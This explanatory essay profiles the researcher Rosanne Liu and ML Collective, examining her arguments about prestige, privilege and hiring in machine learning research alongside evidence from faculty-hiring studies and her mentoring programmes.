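# Rosanne Liu on who gets to do machine learning research

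## Who is Rosanne Liu, and how did ML Collective begin?

Rosanne Liu is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks learn. Since 2020 she has also worked on the problem of how people get into research. With Jason Yosinski, a colleague from Uber, she founded ML Collective, a volunteer-run nonprofit that offers free research collaboration and mentorship. Members don't need to work or study at a university or company lab. According to ICLR, she was its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) chair from 2022 to 2024 and held the same role at NeurIPS in 2023. Both are among the three main machine learning conferences. Her central complaint is that the field mistakes early arrivals' habits and advantages for talent.

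### Northwestern and Uber

Liu earned her PhD in computer science at Northwestern University in Illinois. Cohere For AI, a research community that hosted one of her talks, reports that she used neural networks there to help discover new materials and to improve the fuel efficiency of hybrid vehicles. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Liu (2023) gave a keynote at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African machine learning researchers. In her slides, *A self-serving approach to living a good life as a researcher*, she wrote that she had never had a computer before college and summed up her doctoral career as "2 PhD attempts, 1 ~success".

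She then joined Uber AI Labs, the ride-hailing company's research group, as one of its 15 founding members and, according to Cohere For AI, the only woman among them. Yosinski was also on the founding team. According to *Jason Yosinski CV*, the lab grew from 14 people to more than 120, and he started and co-led a research group there called Deep Collective. The CV also lists eight conference papers that he and Liu wrote together between 2018 and 2020. The two had therefore worked together, and Yosinski had used "Collective" in a group's name, before they founded ML Collective.

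One of those papers shows the kind of research Liu likes. Training normally adjusts every parameter of a network, and there may be millions. She and her co-authors wondered how few numbers one could get away with adjusting. They froze the network at its random starting point, θ₀, and let it move only according to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ is the full list of parameters, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a much shorter list of numbers, the only part that training may change. They tried different lengths of z to find the shortest with which the network reached 90% of its usual performance. They called that length the intrinsic dimension of the problem. For a simple network reading handwritten digits it came to about 750, and it stayed near there when they made the network wider. For a game of balancing a pole on a cart it was four.

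Nobody had asked for this number, and the work beat no benchmark, but the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Deep Learning Classics and Trends, with Dr. Rosanne Liu* (2024) credits it with inspiring LoRA, now a standard way to adapt a large language model with less computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In her Indaba slides, Liu called her papers more "cute" than groundbreaking, which seems too modest for this one.

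### How the field publishes

Machine learning researchers earn their reputations largely through papers at a few annual conferences, whereas careers in many other sciences rest on journal articles. The most important conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with lighter reviewing and less prestige.

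Authors submit an anonymous paper of roughly eight to ten pages by a fixed deadline. The organisers send it to volunteer reviewers, often three or four, many of whom have papers of their own in the same round. Each reviewer writes comments and gives a score, and the authors have a short period to reply. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher who handles a batch of submissions, then reads the reviews and replies, gets the reviewers to discuss their disagreements, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The programme chairs, who run the whole process, make the final decision. Most submissions are rejected. The three conferences have deadlines at different times of year, so a team can revise a rejected paper and send it to the next one within months. ICLR conducts much of this process on a website where anyone can read the submissions and reviews.

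Most researchers share a paper before reviewers decide whether to accept it. They post a public version, called a preprint, usually on arXiv, a server that screens submissions lightly but does not peer-review them. Other people can read and cite the paper within days. A first-time author may need an endorsement from someone who already publishes there, which is easier to get for a researcher with colleagues than for an unaffiliated one.

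Acceptance matters for jobs because employers can count accepted papers. A recruiter who can't judge a paper on training dynamics can still see that NeurIPS accepted it and where the applicant's name falls in the author list. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior person who supervised it. Liu thinks acceptance now counts for less. In Weights & Biases' *Rosanne Liu*, the transcript of an interview with her, she recalled a time when one accepted paper at a top conference would probably get its author the job they wanted. By late 2020, she said, so many people had accepted papers that employers were starting to look at citations as well. She also compared acceptance to drawing a lottery ticket, and advised newcomers to put good work on arXiv and worry less about getting it accepted. That advice is easier to follow for someone who already has a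 career, and she conceded in the same interview that having a paper still "helps so much".

### Out of work in 2020

Uber closed its AI lab in May 2020, during its pandemic job cuts. According to his CV, Yosinski left Uber and co-founded ML Collective in the same month, June 2020.

Liu gave her account on Gradient Dissent, a podcast produced by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine learning experiments. The episode, *Conducting fundamental machine learning research as a non-profit* (2021), came out on 5 February 2021, but Liu mentions in it that NeurIPS 2020 is a week away, so the conversation took place around the start of December 2020. ML Collective was then six months old and had no funding.

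Liu said the change in her life was "spurred by a misfortune". She was out of work, and no employer offered the working environment she wanted. Employers also kept turning her down, which she called heartbreaking, and she took the rejections as a signal that she did not meet their standards. She decided to "just change the hiring system" rather than respond in the usual way, by working on herself until she met those standards. She would build her own organisation and recruit researchers by different criteria.

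She was frank about how unfinished ML Collective was. She told the hosts that one wrong decision could turn it into "a not so good organization", and when they asked how she had made it sustainable, she suggested they ask again in three years. She had spent half a day designing a logo because nobody else was doing it, and a night laying out virtual rooms for an online event, and had begun to doubt whether she was still a researcher. She wanted a lab in the academic style, the only kind the founders knew how to run, but with no employment and no graduation. Members would keep their jobs elsewhere and do research as some people do art on the side. If she had to choose one measure of ML Collective, it would be the number of new collaborations formed.

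The new arrangement also changed how she saw other researchers. She said she had been miserable in her industry job, despite the pay and publications, because she viewed everyone outside her team as a competitor. If another group had the same idea at the same time, she felt she had lost. At ML Collective, she came to see such groups as possible collaborators. She wasn't sure why her attitude had shifted, but she offered one unflattering possibility, that people who work without pay start to believe the work must be noble.

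In July 2024, Liu gave a different account on the Super Data Science Podcast, one that didn't mention her own job search. She said the nonprofit grew out of frustration with research training in general. The normal path runs through a PhD, perhaps some postdoctoral posts, and many papers. She called it rigid and opaque, and said that how a student fares depends on the luck of getting a good advisor. In her account, people who get lost on that path, or who have no lab at all, need somewhere to show their work and hear what is wrong with it.

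The two accounts are compatible, and the earlier one is probably the better guide to why ML Collective began when it did, since Liu gave it within months of the events. Both are her own testimony, and she named no employer and gave no reasons for the rejections, so we can learn her motive from them but not whether the employers judged her wrongly. Liu told her Indaba audience that she had never been a standard candidate, yet by 2020 she had a doctorate, several years at a corporate lab and a run of papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Most of the people ML Collective set out to help had much less to show an employer. One could take her case as evidence that even a strong record doesn't protect a researcher in a bad year for hiring, a narrower claim than the one she later made about the field's standards.

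She is still interested in making rejection visible. In the 2024 interview she described the "failure CV", a public page where researchers list failed job applications and rejected papers, so that newcomers don't judge research by other people's announcements. She said she tries to do this herself, and that the idea had not spread as widely as she wanted.

ML Collective survived the three years. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a tax-exempt charity under American law, and according to ML Collective, volunteers still run all of it. In *The ML Collective Open Collaboration Social @ ICLR 2024*, slides for a social event in May 2024, Liu, Entezari and colleagues (2024) reported that its Discord chat server had more than 6,000 people. That figure measures interest, not how many people became researchers, since joining a chat server takes only a minute.

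### The reading group

The oldest part of ML Collective is a weekly reading group, "Deep Learning: Classics and Trends", which Liu and Yosinski began at Uber in 2018, before the collective existed. Each week a researcher presents a paper and the audience discusses it. At first the group was for people at the company. Liu gradually opened it to guests, who had to come to the building, and when the pandemic moved it online she opened it to anyone in the world.

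Every Thursday she emails the list with details of Friday's talk, sometimes adding a quotation or a poem because, she says, six years of official announcements would get boring. In July 2024 she thought the list had about 4,000 people, but the slides from two months earlier have "3000+", so both numbers are approximate.

Liu told the Super Data Science Podcast that Twitter already promotes plenty of papers, so she tries to act as a counterweight when choosing papers. She looks for ones that got little attention because they lack a famous author or the right buzzword, and especially for junior authors, who need practice at giving talks. She also gave a practical reason, which is that researchers with obscure papers have emptier calendars.

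She doesn't apply this preference strictly. ML Collective's video list includes *Research Jam #26* and three sessions on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator and one of the most talked-about systems of 2022. In June 2025 a researcher presented interpretability work from Anthropic, a leading AI company. ML Collective's posts show that the group was still holding talks in August 2025, seven years after it began, which is a long run for a free weekly event that depends on volunteers.

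### Google, and the record of her views

Liu did go back to an ordinary research job, while continuing to run ML Collective. By June 2022, when she appeared on The Gradient Podcast (*Rosanne Liu*, 2022), a different programme from Gradient Dissent, she was a research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's two big AI labs. A month later, in slides for a newcomers' workshop at ICML (*Collaborations in ML*, Liu, 2022), she described her life as a ladder that had "suddenly turned into a jungle gym". She credited that change with leading her to both ML Collective and Brain, which she praised as more bottom-up than most labs.

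Google merged its Brain and DeepMind labs in April 2023, and by that September Liu listed her affiliation as Google DeepMind. She was still a research scientist there in July 2024, and ICLR's biography from that year also lists her as a manager. Many online profiles are older, and Google Research's own page about her, *Rosanne Liu*, still lists her at Google Brain.

Liu has not written a book or a long paper setting out her case. Her views are scattered over talks, interviews and short pieces of writing, and the main ones are these:

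| Date | Occasion | Form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Interview on Gradient Dissent | Recording and full transcript |
| June 2022 | Interview on The Gradient Podcast | Recording, 75 minutes |
| July 2022 | Talk on collaboration at ICML's workshop for newcomers | 33 slides |
| September 2023 | Keynote at the Deep Learning Indaba | 58 slides |
| May 2024 | "I Hope You Still Try" | Short essay |
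| July 2024 | Interview on the Super Data Science Podcast | Recording and full transcript |

ML Collective's video list also includes a five-minute address on broadening participation from the opening of ICLR 2022, a 90-second pitch for gender equality, and an hour-long recording on the "unreasonably narrow path" of AI research. The list doesn't name the recording's speaker, but it is very likely Liu, because the title matches a segment of her Gradient Podcast interview word for word.

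The interviews are the fullest of these sources, because Liu gives reasons, hedges and sometimes argues against herself, though the Weights & Biases transcript has errors (it gives the title of one of her papers, "Loss Change Allocation", as "Last Change Allocation"). The slides are terse. Much of the 2022 deck repeats the same few lines, adding one each time, and she made the connecting argument aloud. She also wrote posts for the ICLR blog as DEI chair, about programmes such as Tiny Papers, the conference's track for very short papers. They are a good source for what the organisers did but a weaker one for her private opinion, since she was writing on behalf of a conference.

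## Who does she say is kept out, and why?

In late 2020, Liu described ML Collective's intended members, starting with people whom big industrial labs find hard to hire. Some have written code since their teens but never took a higher degree, so they lack a CV that "looks immediately hireable". Others have a PhD in another subject and want to move into machine learning. She told Weights & Biases that lacking a degree doesn't make someone a bad researcher. By September 2023, when she spoke at the Deep Learning Indaba, she had a theory of how the field came to overlook such people.

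### How an accident becomes a standard

Liu opened the talk by imagining an airport best-seller that would teach machine learning researchers six skills: reading papers, coding, forming ideas, writing, speaking and building a network. She joked that the field wants an inflated version of each, so a researcher must code "like a 10x engineer" and speak "like a cult leader". She then charted the six skills for different people, showing what each person had and still had to develop. Her examples included a PhD student from a "non-fancy school", a self-taught engineer from a country where people don't speak English, and someone who is shy. All of them are held to one "gold standard", and some people are born much closer to it than others.

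So far this is a complaint about unequal starts, and more teaching might answer it. Her next claim goes further. In machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answers against which researchers score a model. Liu said the gold standard is not a ground truth but a "happen-to-be", and she gave it a short history:

1. At first there was nothing.
2. Some people got ahead, almost entirely by luck.
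3. They opened doors for people like themselves, and their arbitrary traits began to pass for "the way to be".
4. Repetition turned those traits into the standard.

Alongside the supposedly legitimate standards, she listed "absurd biases", including a low voice, a catchy name, height in men, and being "pretty but not too pretty" in women.

Her slides offer no evidence for this history, and the part about luck is the hardest to check. But a weaker claim would be enough for her argument. If the early entrants succeeded for a mixture of reasons, and the people who hired after them copied all their traits, the standard would still contain plenty that has nothing to do with research. Her argument is much stronger against some parts of the standard than others. An accent or a famous school may well be included only because of who arrived first, but coding and clear writing would help any researcher.

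### The recipe, and the case for it

Liu then wrote out a "recipe for a stellar scientist candidate":

- an elite school, a famous advisor and flawless grades
- three or four internships at top industrial labs before graduating
- many first-author papers, preferably with famous last authors, then some middle-author papers to look "collaborative", then a few last-author papers to show "leadership"
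- a run of papers on one topic, to become "the expert", before branching out to show "broad interests"
- as a bonus, a name that people recognise on Twitter

The satire exaggerates only a little. The authorship pattern is roughly what happens to anyone who starts as a student and ends up supervising students. But the ingredients are linked. A student at an elite school has a better chance of getting a famous advisor, who can recommend the student for internships and whose name then appears last on the papers. An employer who looks for all four may be counting one early advantage four times.

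Next to a devil emoji, she raised the obvious objection that employers have hired this way for decades and the people they hired "all turned out great".

Part of her answer was survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a selection method only by the people it selected. Others may be just as good, but nobody hired them, so nobody found out. This criticism is correct, because a lab that sees only its own hires can't credit its rubric for their success. But the same lack of evidence means the lab can't conclude that the people it rejected would have done as well. To find out, it would have to hire some people who fail the rubric and follow their careers.

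The scarcity of research jobs also matters. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) describes frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models, as having few research openings, while product companies have many more jobs that lean towards engineering. With few posts and many good applicants, a lab could be pleased with the results of almost any sensible rubric. This supports Liu's case against the recipe. The scarcity also means that a fairer recipe would change who gets hired but not the number of people hired.

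She also replied that much of what employers call talent is privilege and the opportunities it brings. Outside researchers have tested a similar claim, and their results mostly support hers.

Her last reply was the pun "When we converge, we don't train/learn." A training run converges when further steps hardly change the network any more. By analogy, a field that has settled on one type of researcher stops improving. But a network may also converge on a good solution, so she still needs a reason to think the field has settled on a poor one. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science* (2025), a study of co-authorship among computer scientists, gives her some support. It reports that professors at top departments sit near the centre of the co-authorship network and those at low-ranked ones near its edge, and warns that the field may undervalue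 good ideas from outside the centre.

### Talent or privilege?

Professors at prestigious departments publish more and collect more citations. Those departments may choose better people, or they may make people more productive. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing matched pairs, using records for 2,453 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

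They first took pairs who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at different ones. Over the first five years in the job, the person with the grander doctorate did not publish more, but did receive 301 more citations on average. They then took pairs with similar training and similar records before hiring. The one who landed at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average over the next five years, and received 344 more citations. (The median citation gap was a more modest 112.)

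Way and colleagues found little sign that the better departments had simply picked more productive people. For every ten places higher a department ranked, its new hires had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they arrived. Prestigious departments didn't get rid of more people, either. That left the workplace as the most likely explanation, though the researchers couldn't say exactly how it helps. Departments with more doctoral students per professor did tend to publish more.

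This is good evidence for Liu's argument. An elite doctorate is at the top of her recipe, but among people who had found faculty jobs, it did not predict how much they went on to write. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports something similar about Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, the four departments that had trained a plurality of the faculty it examined. Their most prolific 1% of authors wrote more than their counterparts elsewhere, but the rest were about as productive as authors at other institutions. Across six scientific and technical fields, *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* found that researchers at elite institutions had published only 8.5% more papers by mid-career but received 62.1% more citations.

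There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Way and colleagues. They acknowledged that hiring committees might detect something their matching missed, such as charisma or the strength of a recommendation letter. And everyone in their data had been hired, so the study leaves out the people Liu cares about most. One finding also fits poorly with her theory. If departments held graduates of lesser schools to a much higher bar, the few who cleared it should outperform their colleagues, but they published about the same amount. I wouldn't call this a refutation, because averages can hide a difference among borderline candidates.

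The famous advisor is a harder case. In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tried to predict which computer scientists would get their first faculty job at a top-ten department. (This Liu is David Liu of Northeastern University.) Of the 1,974 people hired between 2010 and 2020, 445 got jobs at one. Adding data on who had written papers with whom improved a model based on candidates' publication records and the rank of their PhD departments by 7.3%. The gain was largest for the most elite departments. Dies and colleagues suggest that co-authors serve as a proxy for the people who write a candidate's references.

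That fits Liu's account of opportunities going to the well connected. But famous advisors may also teach well. *Birth of prominent scientists* cites Ham and Weinberg, who studied Nobel laureates and found that working among other prize winners made scientists more likely to begin their own prize-winning work. If famous advisors do teach well, an employer who prefers their students is rewarding both privilege and training, and may be unable to tell them apart. Liu's phrase "opportunity access" arguably covers both, since the student became a better researcher through an opportunity they didn't earn.

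### The PhD path, and how long a start lasts

Liu sees problems with the PhD even before graduates look for jobs. She told the Super Data Science Podcast that many students enter graduate school because they think that's what one does, without knowing what the training is for. She called the academic system old-fashioned and "very top-down", and said many people "get screwed up" in it.

A poor start is also hard to undo. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 295,089 professors across all fields at American universities that award PhDs. About a fifth of universities had trained 80% of the professors with American doctorates, and differences in size didn't explain this. Professors trained at universities that produce few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year. *Why so Few,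 Still?* summarises an earlier study of about 19,000 professors in computer science, business and history, in which at most 14% found jobs at institutions more prestigious than the one that trained them.

Professors' later moves between universities don't change the hierarchy much. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) compared a ranking of universities based on first hires with one based on later moves. Of the universities in the top tenth by later moves, 74% were also in the top tenth by first hires.

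All this concerns professors, but Liu was talking mainly about machine learning, where companies do much of the hiring and need not copy universities. Still, even software can judge people by their institution's name. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), four language models scored candidates in five professional fields and gave higher scores to those from prestigious institutions, while the ethnicity suggested by a candidate's name made no significant difference. A prestigious journal counted 5.7 times as much as a prestigious institution, so it more than made up for an obscure institution. An employer who used such a model to sort applications would automatically favor prestigious institutions and journals, two of the ingredients in Liu's recipe.

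### What she means by diversity

Her proposed remedy has an odd feature. She told the Indaba audience that she never trusts humans to be free of bias, because favouritism is "strongly initialized in us". She therefore asked anyone "non-standard" who had made it somewhere to open doors for others like them. That is the same behaviour that created the standard in her own history. It makes sense only if favouritism is here to stay, in which case the best one can do is to have many different kinds of people in a position to practise it. (Her other remedy, collaboration, asks less of people in power.)

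This explains why her idea of diversity is so wide. On the Super Data Science Podcast she complained that the same kind of people dominate the popular research areas, and added that she was "not even talking about race or gender". She meant people with the same background and training, who all seem to have started playing computer games at about three. Newcomers keep hearing that story and conclude that they don't belong. Liu got her first computer at 21, and she tells people that if she can do computer science research, anyone can.

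This is kind encouragement, but as an argument it has the fault she found in the employers' defence, since she is one of the people who got through. Her case proves that someone can start late and still succeed, but we don't hear from the late starters who gave up.

The older categories still matter under the wider definition. Wapman and colleagues found that between 2011 and 2020 the share of women among new professors did not change significantly in 100 of 107 fields, and fell in the other seven. Women's share of all professors rose mainly because most of those retiring were men. *Why so Few, Still?* summarises a study in which men in computer science ended up at more prestigious places than women did. Early access to computers is a useful addition to the list, and few application forms ask about it.

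### Can a company put diversity first?

In the 2020 interview, one of the hosts asked Liu for one cheap thing any company could do to hire more diverse people. She didn't name one, but said that a company's main goal is to keep itself running, so diversity comes second or even third. A lab that wants its next paper quickly will hire whoever can write it fastest. She thought only an organisation that doesn't seek profit could make levelling the playing field its whole job.

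The difficulty is that universities are mostly public or non-profit, yet Wapman and colleagues found extreme concentration there. Competition for standing and grants seems to be enough to produce it. Liu partly saw this, since she wanted nonprofits that pursue neither profit nor productivity, which excludes most universities.

Companies have also given some people a way into research. Google ran an 18-month residency in which people without a doctorate in AI did research. Liu said in the same interview that a resident at Uber led the work on "Loss Change Allocation", which appeared at NeurIPS in 2019. Cohere For AI was a non-profit lab alongside the company Cohere. Sara Hooker, who led it, told NeurIPS (2023) that the lab was trying to create "more points of entry" into research.

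Two of Liu's claims are in tension. If the people whom employers overlook are just as good, a greedy company should want to hire them, since its rivals aren't bidding, and if greedy companies keep turning them down, perhaps the recipe selects for something useful. Liu could reply that overlooked people are as good in the long run but need a year or two of training first. A company that paid for the training might then lose them to a competitor. I think that is her best answer, and it shifts the complaint from prejudice to who pays for training. It also gives nonprofits a clearer purpose than the general claim that companies care about other things.

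### Money, visas and Kigali

As a DEI chair, Liu dealt with more practical barriers. Erin Grant, her co-chair at NeurIPS in 2023, defined the job as anything "not set in place right now". For instance, when people wrote in to ask why all the speakers were of the same race, the chairs raised it with whoever had invited the speakers. Much of the work was giving money to people who couldn't otherwise afford to travel and present. The chairs also wrote official letters for people who needed visas, though Liu admitted they had no power over the border officials who read the letters.

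Either of these hurdles can stop a researcher whose paper has been accepted, and neither depends on what anyone thinks of the work. Organisers can remove some of them by moving the conference, as ICLR did in May 2023 when it met in Kigali, Rwanda. This was the first time a major machine learning conference had been held in Africa. According to ICLR's *Tiny Papers Strike Back*, which Liu wrote with Thomas Burns and Krystal Maughan, the number of attendees based in Africa rose from 16 to 261. They called this a "more than 13-fold" increase, but by their figures it was about 16-fold.

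The three played down their own part, writing that the organisers' choice of location accounted for most of that year's progress on inclusion. Attendance doesn't show how many of the 261 had papers there, found collaborators or later got research jobs. ICLR also moved to Vienna the next year. But getting those people to the conference didn't require changing the hiring standard or anyone's mind about what talent looks like.

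## How does she think people without a lab can learn research?

Travel money and visa letters help people who already have a paper to present. Liu has put more of her effort into an earlier stage, when someone wants to do research but has nobody to do it with.

### What free papers can't teach

Anyone with an internet connection can read most machine learning papers, and often download the code and take a course as well. *Open Collaboration in ML Research* (Ng, Gu and colleagues), the announcement of a 2021 ICML social event whose six organisers included Liu and Yosinski, called such resources "only part of the equation". The organisers argued that people become researchers by coding, plotting, debugging and writing with mentors or peers, but admitted that this is much harder to share because research groups don't scale the way websites do.

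Liu told Weights & Biases that someone working alone is like a generator without a discriminator. A generative adversarial network trains these two networks against each other. The generator produces, say, fake photographs, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator improves only because of the discriminator's feedback. A lone researcher lacks such feedback, which can be as small as a suggestion to add one more line to a plot.

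She described a mistake that newcomers make. Many papers show a diagram with many branches and report that the whole system outperforms others. She called that good engineering but not science, because the reader can't tell which branch caused the improvement. Authors should run an ablation study, which means removing one part at a time and measuring what changes, and should compare their method with existing ones. A beginner could learn these rules from a checklist, but it's harder to learn to judge whether an idea deserves six months of work.

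Her own experience complicates the argument a little. In the same interview, she said she had become a good judge of papers in areas where she had never published. When the hosts asked how, she answered, "I just read a lot." So reading does train judgement, at least in someone who has a doctorate and several years of lab experience.

She also thinks people need a reason to continue. In *Reflection on the DEI Initiative at ICLR 2022*, Liu and Maughan (2022) each described how they came to research. Liu didn't love it until she had finished her PhD and found a great mentor and a supportive team. She credited her change of mind to "just one positive experience". Maughan had volunteered at a programming languages conference, the only volunteer who wasn't a PhD student, and a professor there encouraged her to apply to graduate school. Both stories are about encouragement at least as much as technical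 feedback. Encouragement takes far less time to give, since one conversation may be enough, whereas useful feedback on a project can take months.

### Working with strangers

Liu uses "collaboration" more narrowly than most people do. In her July 2022 talk at ICML, she said it means working with people "you would not normally work with". That excludes working with an advisor or manager, with one's students or family, or with the same group for a second time. She calls it open collaboration when people do this voluntarily, outside their own employer or lab.

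Liu thinks a stranger can help a researcher out of a rut, and she argued for this with an analogy from training neural networks. A network learns in small steps, each meant to reduce its error, and it can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than any nearby but worse than others further away. Researchers therefore add randomness by computing each step from a random handful of examples, switching off random parts of the network, or distorting the training data. This noise may make any one step worse, but it can move the network away from a poor solution.

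Her own work suggests that such a process can succeed despite a lot of waste. "Loss Change Allocation", the 2019 paper from Uber, divided each change in a network's error among its parameters. At any moment, more than half of the parameters were increasing the error, yet the network still learned.

But engineers usually reduce the noise as training goes on so that the network can settle, and Liu's definition has no equivalent phase. Under her definition, a team that works well together and writes a second paper is no longer collaborating, so at most the first of her eight conference papers with Yosinski was a collaboration. The definition works better as advice to people who always work with the same colleagues than as a description of how good research gets done.

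Liu acknowledged that open collaboration is not the fastest route to success. On one slide she wrote that it had no short-term benefit on any measurable scale, though on a later slide she softened this to a long warm-up before any reward. People who work this way may see others publish their ideas first, and may be exploited, embarrassed or hurt. When a host of the 2020 interview suggested that more connections might speed up science, Liu doubted it because new partners first have to learn each other's working styles. She added that if it were faster, more people would be doing it.

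*EleutherAI* (2022), a research group's account of working mainly in public, disagrees with her about speed. It lists faster collaboration among the benefits of openness, along with participants from non-traditional backgrounds, though the group is reporting on its own methods. Perhaps a standing group works faster because its members have to get through the awkward introductions only once.

In the ICML talk, Liu asked people to take on these burdens only if they had some autonomy, some freedom to choose, and "more than one terms in their objective for success", by which she meant that they wanted something besides papers. She told everyone else they didn't have to. This division is sensible because a professor with a permanent post loses little when a project with a stranger fails, while a student near the end of their funding could lose a thesis chapter. But established researchers also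 need new partners least, and she offers them no reward beyond fresh ideas and the satisfaction of helping. In 2020 she had asked them to check, with every paper, whether they had included someone new.

BIG-bench, a collection of tests for large language models, is the largest open collaboration she has helped with, and it avoided much of the friction. It has 442 authors at 132 institutions. Liu was a core organiser, though a Google team had started it before she joined the company. She told the Super Data Science Podcast that anyone could submit a test in a standard format, and that the core team at Google checked and merged the submissions, ran the models and made the plots. Contributors did not need to know or trust one another. This approach suits a project that splits into small pieces and has a company's staff to assemble them, but a person who writes one test learns only a little about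 research.

### How ML Collective works

ML Collective takes on the harder task of helping people who barely know each other finish whole projects. Liu and her colleagues said in their May 2024 slides that it was for "Anyone in need of a research lab", including retirees, people not yet in college, and people whose lab doesn't support them.

ML Collective has no research agenda, and no central manager assigns the work. In 2024, Liu compared it to a university and said members could work on anything within machine learning. When she doesn't know a member's topic, she tries to find someone who does. Any member can start and lead a project, then join someone else's as what she called "a happy follower".

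ML Collective is organized around open research meetings. It invites junior researchers working "in a vacuum" to give a short presentation at one of its research jams. More experienced people can hold office hours or bring a one-page proposal for a project that a beginner might take up. In late 2020 the group met every two weeks, and Liu described herself as a matchmaker, because she knew everyone but they didn't know each other. Two people would comment on the same graph, notice that they thought alike, and keep talking without her. By 2024 she was calling the nonprofit "almost like entirely an event company". It held online meetings and conference socials, and paid for local chapters' events.

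In her 2023 Indaba slides, Liu described two patterns of mentoring, as well as projects among equals. A mentor may pitch an idea for the mentee to implement, or the mentee may bring an idea and some early results for the mentor to advise on. When the mentor supplies the idea, the beginner gets a problem that someone experienced thinks is worth solving, and the mentor gets help with the work. In 2020 Liu had expected this to attract senior researchers who had nobody to manage at work. It could also become unpaid labour. When the mentee supplies the idea, the beginner practises choosing a problem, but must already be able to produce a first result alone.

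In her slides, Liu lists when to commit and how to keep a voluntary working relationship going as things she thinks about a lot, and she didn't claim to have solved the problem of commitment. She wanted work to be like making friends, and quoted the essayist Tim Kreider, who wrote that friends officially "owe each other nothing". This makes the arrangement pleasant, but it also means that anyone can leave, even a week before a deadline.

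Liu wants members to talk about such failures. Her idea of the failure CV includes job rejections and rejected papers, but also the experiments that failed before one worked and collaborations that went wrong, including those where someone joined, did nothing and still claimed credit. She suggested that people could discuss some of this at unrecorded events. At the ICLR social in May 2024, participants told four-minute "success stories" and then four-minute "horror stories", before writing advice on sticky notes. Hearing about failures probably matters more for unaffiliated researchers than for students in a lab, who can watch their colleagues' experiments fail.

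Liu prefers to judge ML Collective by its number of new collaborations, which fits her 2022 description of the organisation as "serving human before serving science". She judged herself by the number of papers that included her in their acknowledgements. But when only new collaborations are counted, a team that dissolves after two months counts as much as one that finishes its project. Neither her May 2024 slides nor her July 2024 interview gives the number of new collaborations.

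### CoSubmitting Summer

There are better figures for CoSubmitting Summer, which Liu and Maughan ran as DEI chairs of ICLR 2022. They were dissatisfied with one-off gestures, such as free conference registrations, and wanted to support underrepresented researchers and first-time authors for longer. The programme began in the summer of 2021 and lasted eight months. Participants wrote proposals, formed teams, looked for mentors and met regularly, aiming to submit a paper to ICLR or a similar venue.

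Liu and Maughan reported that more than 750 participants joined the programme's Slack, a group-messaging workspace, and that over 20 researchers with more experience offered to be mentors. The programme sponsored 55 projects, each led by at least one person from an underrepresented minority, and spent $17,650 on them in amounts of $200 to $500. The programme led to more than 15 submitted papers.

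That is about $320 a project and somewhat under $1,200 for each paper submitted, which is very cheap. Mentors were scarcer than money. With over 30 participants for each added mentor, most people can't have had much of a mentor's time, unless experienced participants also helped. There was roughly one paper for every four projects and one for every 50 people on the Slack. Those rates aren't damning, since many people join a Slack to look around, and established labs abandon projects too.

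The organisers called the programme a success but admitted several problems. Teams lost momentum, and some had conflicts that the organisers had to help resolve. Reimbursing people in places that ICLR doesn't usually reach was difficult. The original timetable for submitting to ICLR was unrealistic, so many projects went elsewhere. Liu and Maughan wrote that other venues accepted "a lot" of them, without giving a count.

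Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the papers the programme caused. People who sign up for eight months of research are already keen, and some would have written a paper anyway. Others may have gained the confidence to start a project a year later, which would not have been counted. There were too few mentors to go round, so the organisers could have assigned them by lottery and later compared what the winners and losers had written. Liu and Maughan noted that others, including the machine learning conference AISTATS, had since started similar mentoring schemes. This shows that other organisers liked the idea, but it doesn't show that the programme worked.

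### Time and money

Some people manage without any such programme. TWIML AI's *Neural Arithmetic Units & Experiences as an Independent ML Researcher*, released in June 2020, the month ML Collective began, is a podcast interview with Andreas Madsen, an independent researcher in Denmark. His paper had earned a spotlight at ICLR, a distinction above ordinary acceptance, which shows that an unaffiliated researcher can reach a top conference. But he agreed with much of Liu's account of the obstacles. He talked about how hard it is to work with limited resources, how important it is to find peers, and the need to keep one's hopes of acceptance modest.

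ML Collective can give people peers more easily than time. It doesn't employ its members, so they need income from elsewhere. Liu conceded in 2020 that they were paid "even less than academia", and said she would change this if funding arrived. She also thought that people were more motivated when they treated research as a hobby. That may be true of those who stay. An engineer with a good salary and free weekends can do research as a hobby, but someone with two jobs or small children often can't. Volunteers don't have to meet an employer's criteria, but they do need spare time, which tends to favour people who were already comfortable.

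Many of ML Collective's mentors are paid by the companies and universities whose hiring Liu criticises, so the organisation depends on those institutions for their wages. Relying on mentors who already have jobs fits her view that people with secure positions should carry the costs.

Liu told the Super Data Science Podcast in July 2024 that ML Collective also applies for grants from computing suppliers each year and shares the credits among its members. She put the recent amounts at $50,000 to $100,000 in "compute dollars" for 25 to 50 members. That is roughly $1,000 to $4,000 per member, or about $2,000 if the larger amount went to the larger group.

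That determines whether someone with no budget can run an experiment, but it's tiny beside what a leading company provides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how the company's staff use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher's use in October came to $2,400 a day. Fortune (2026) had reported just over $600 for mid-August, so the figure roughly quadrupled in about two months.

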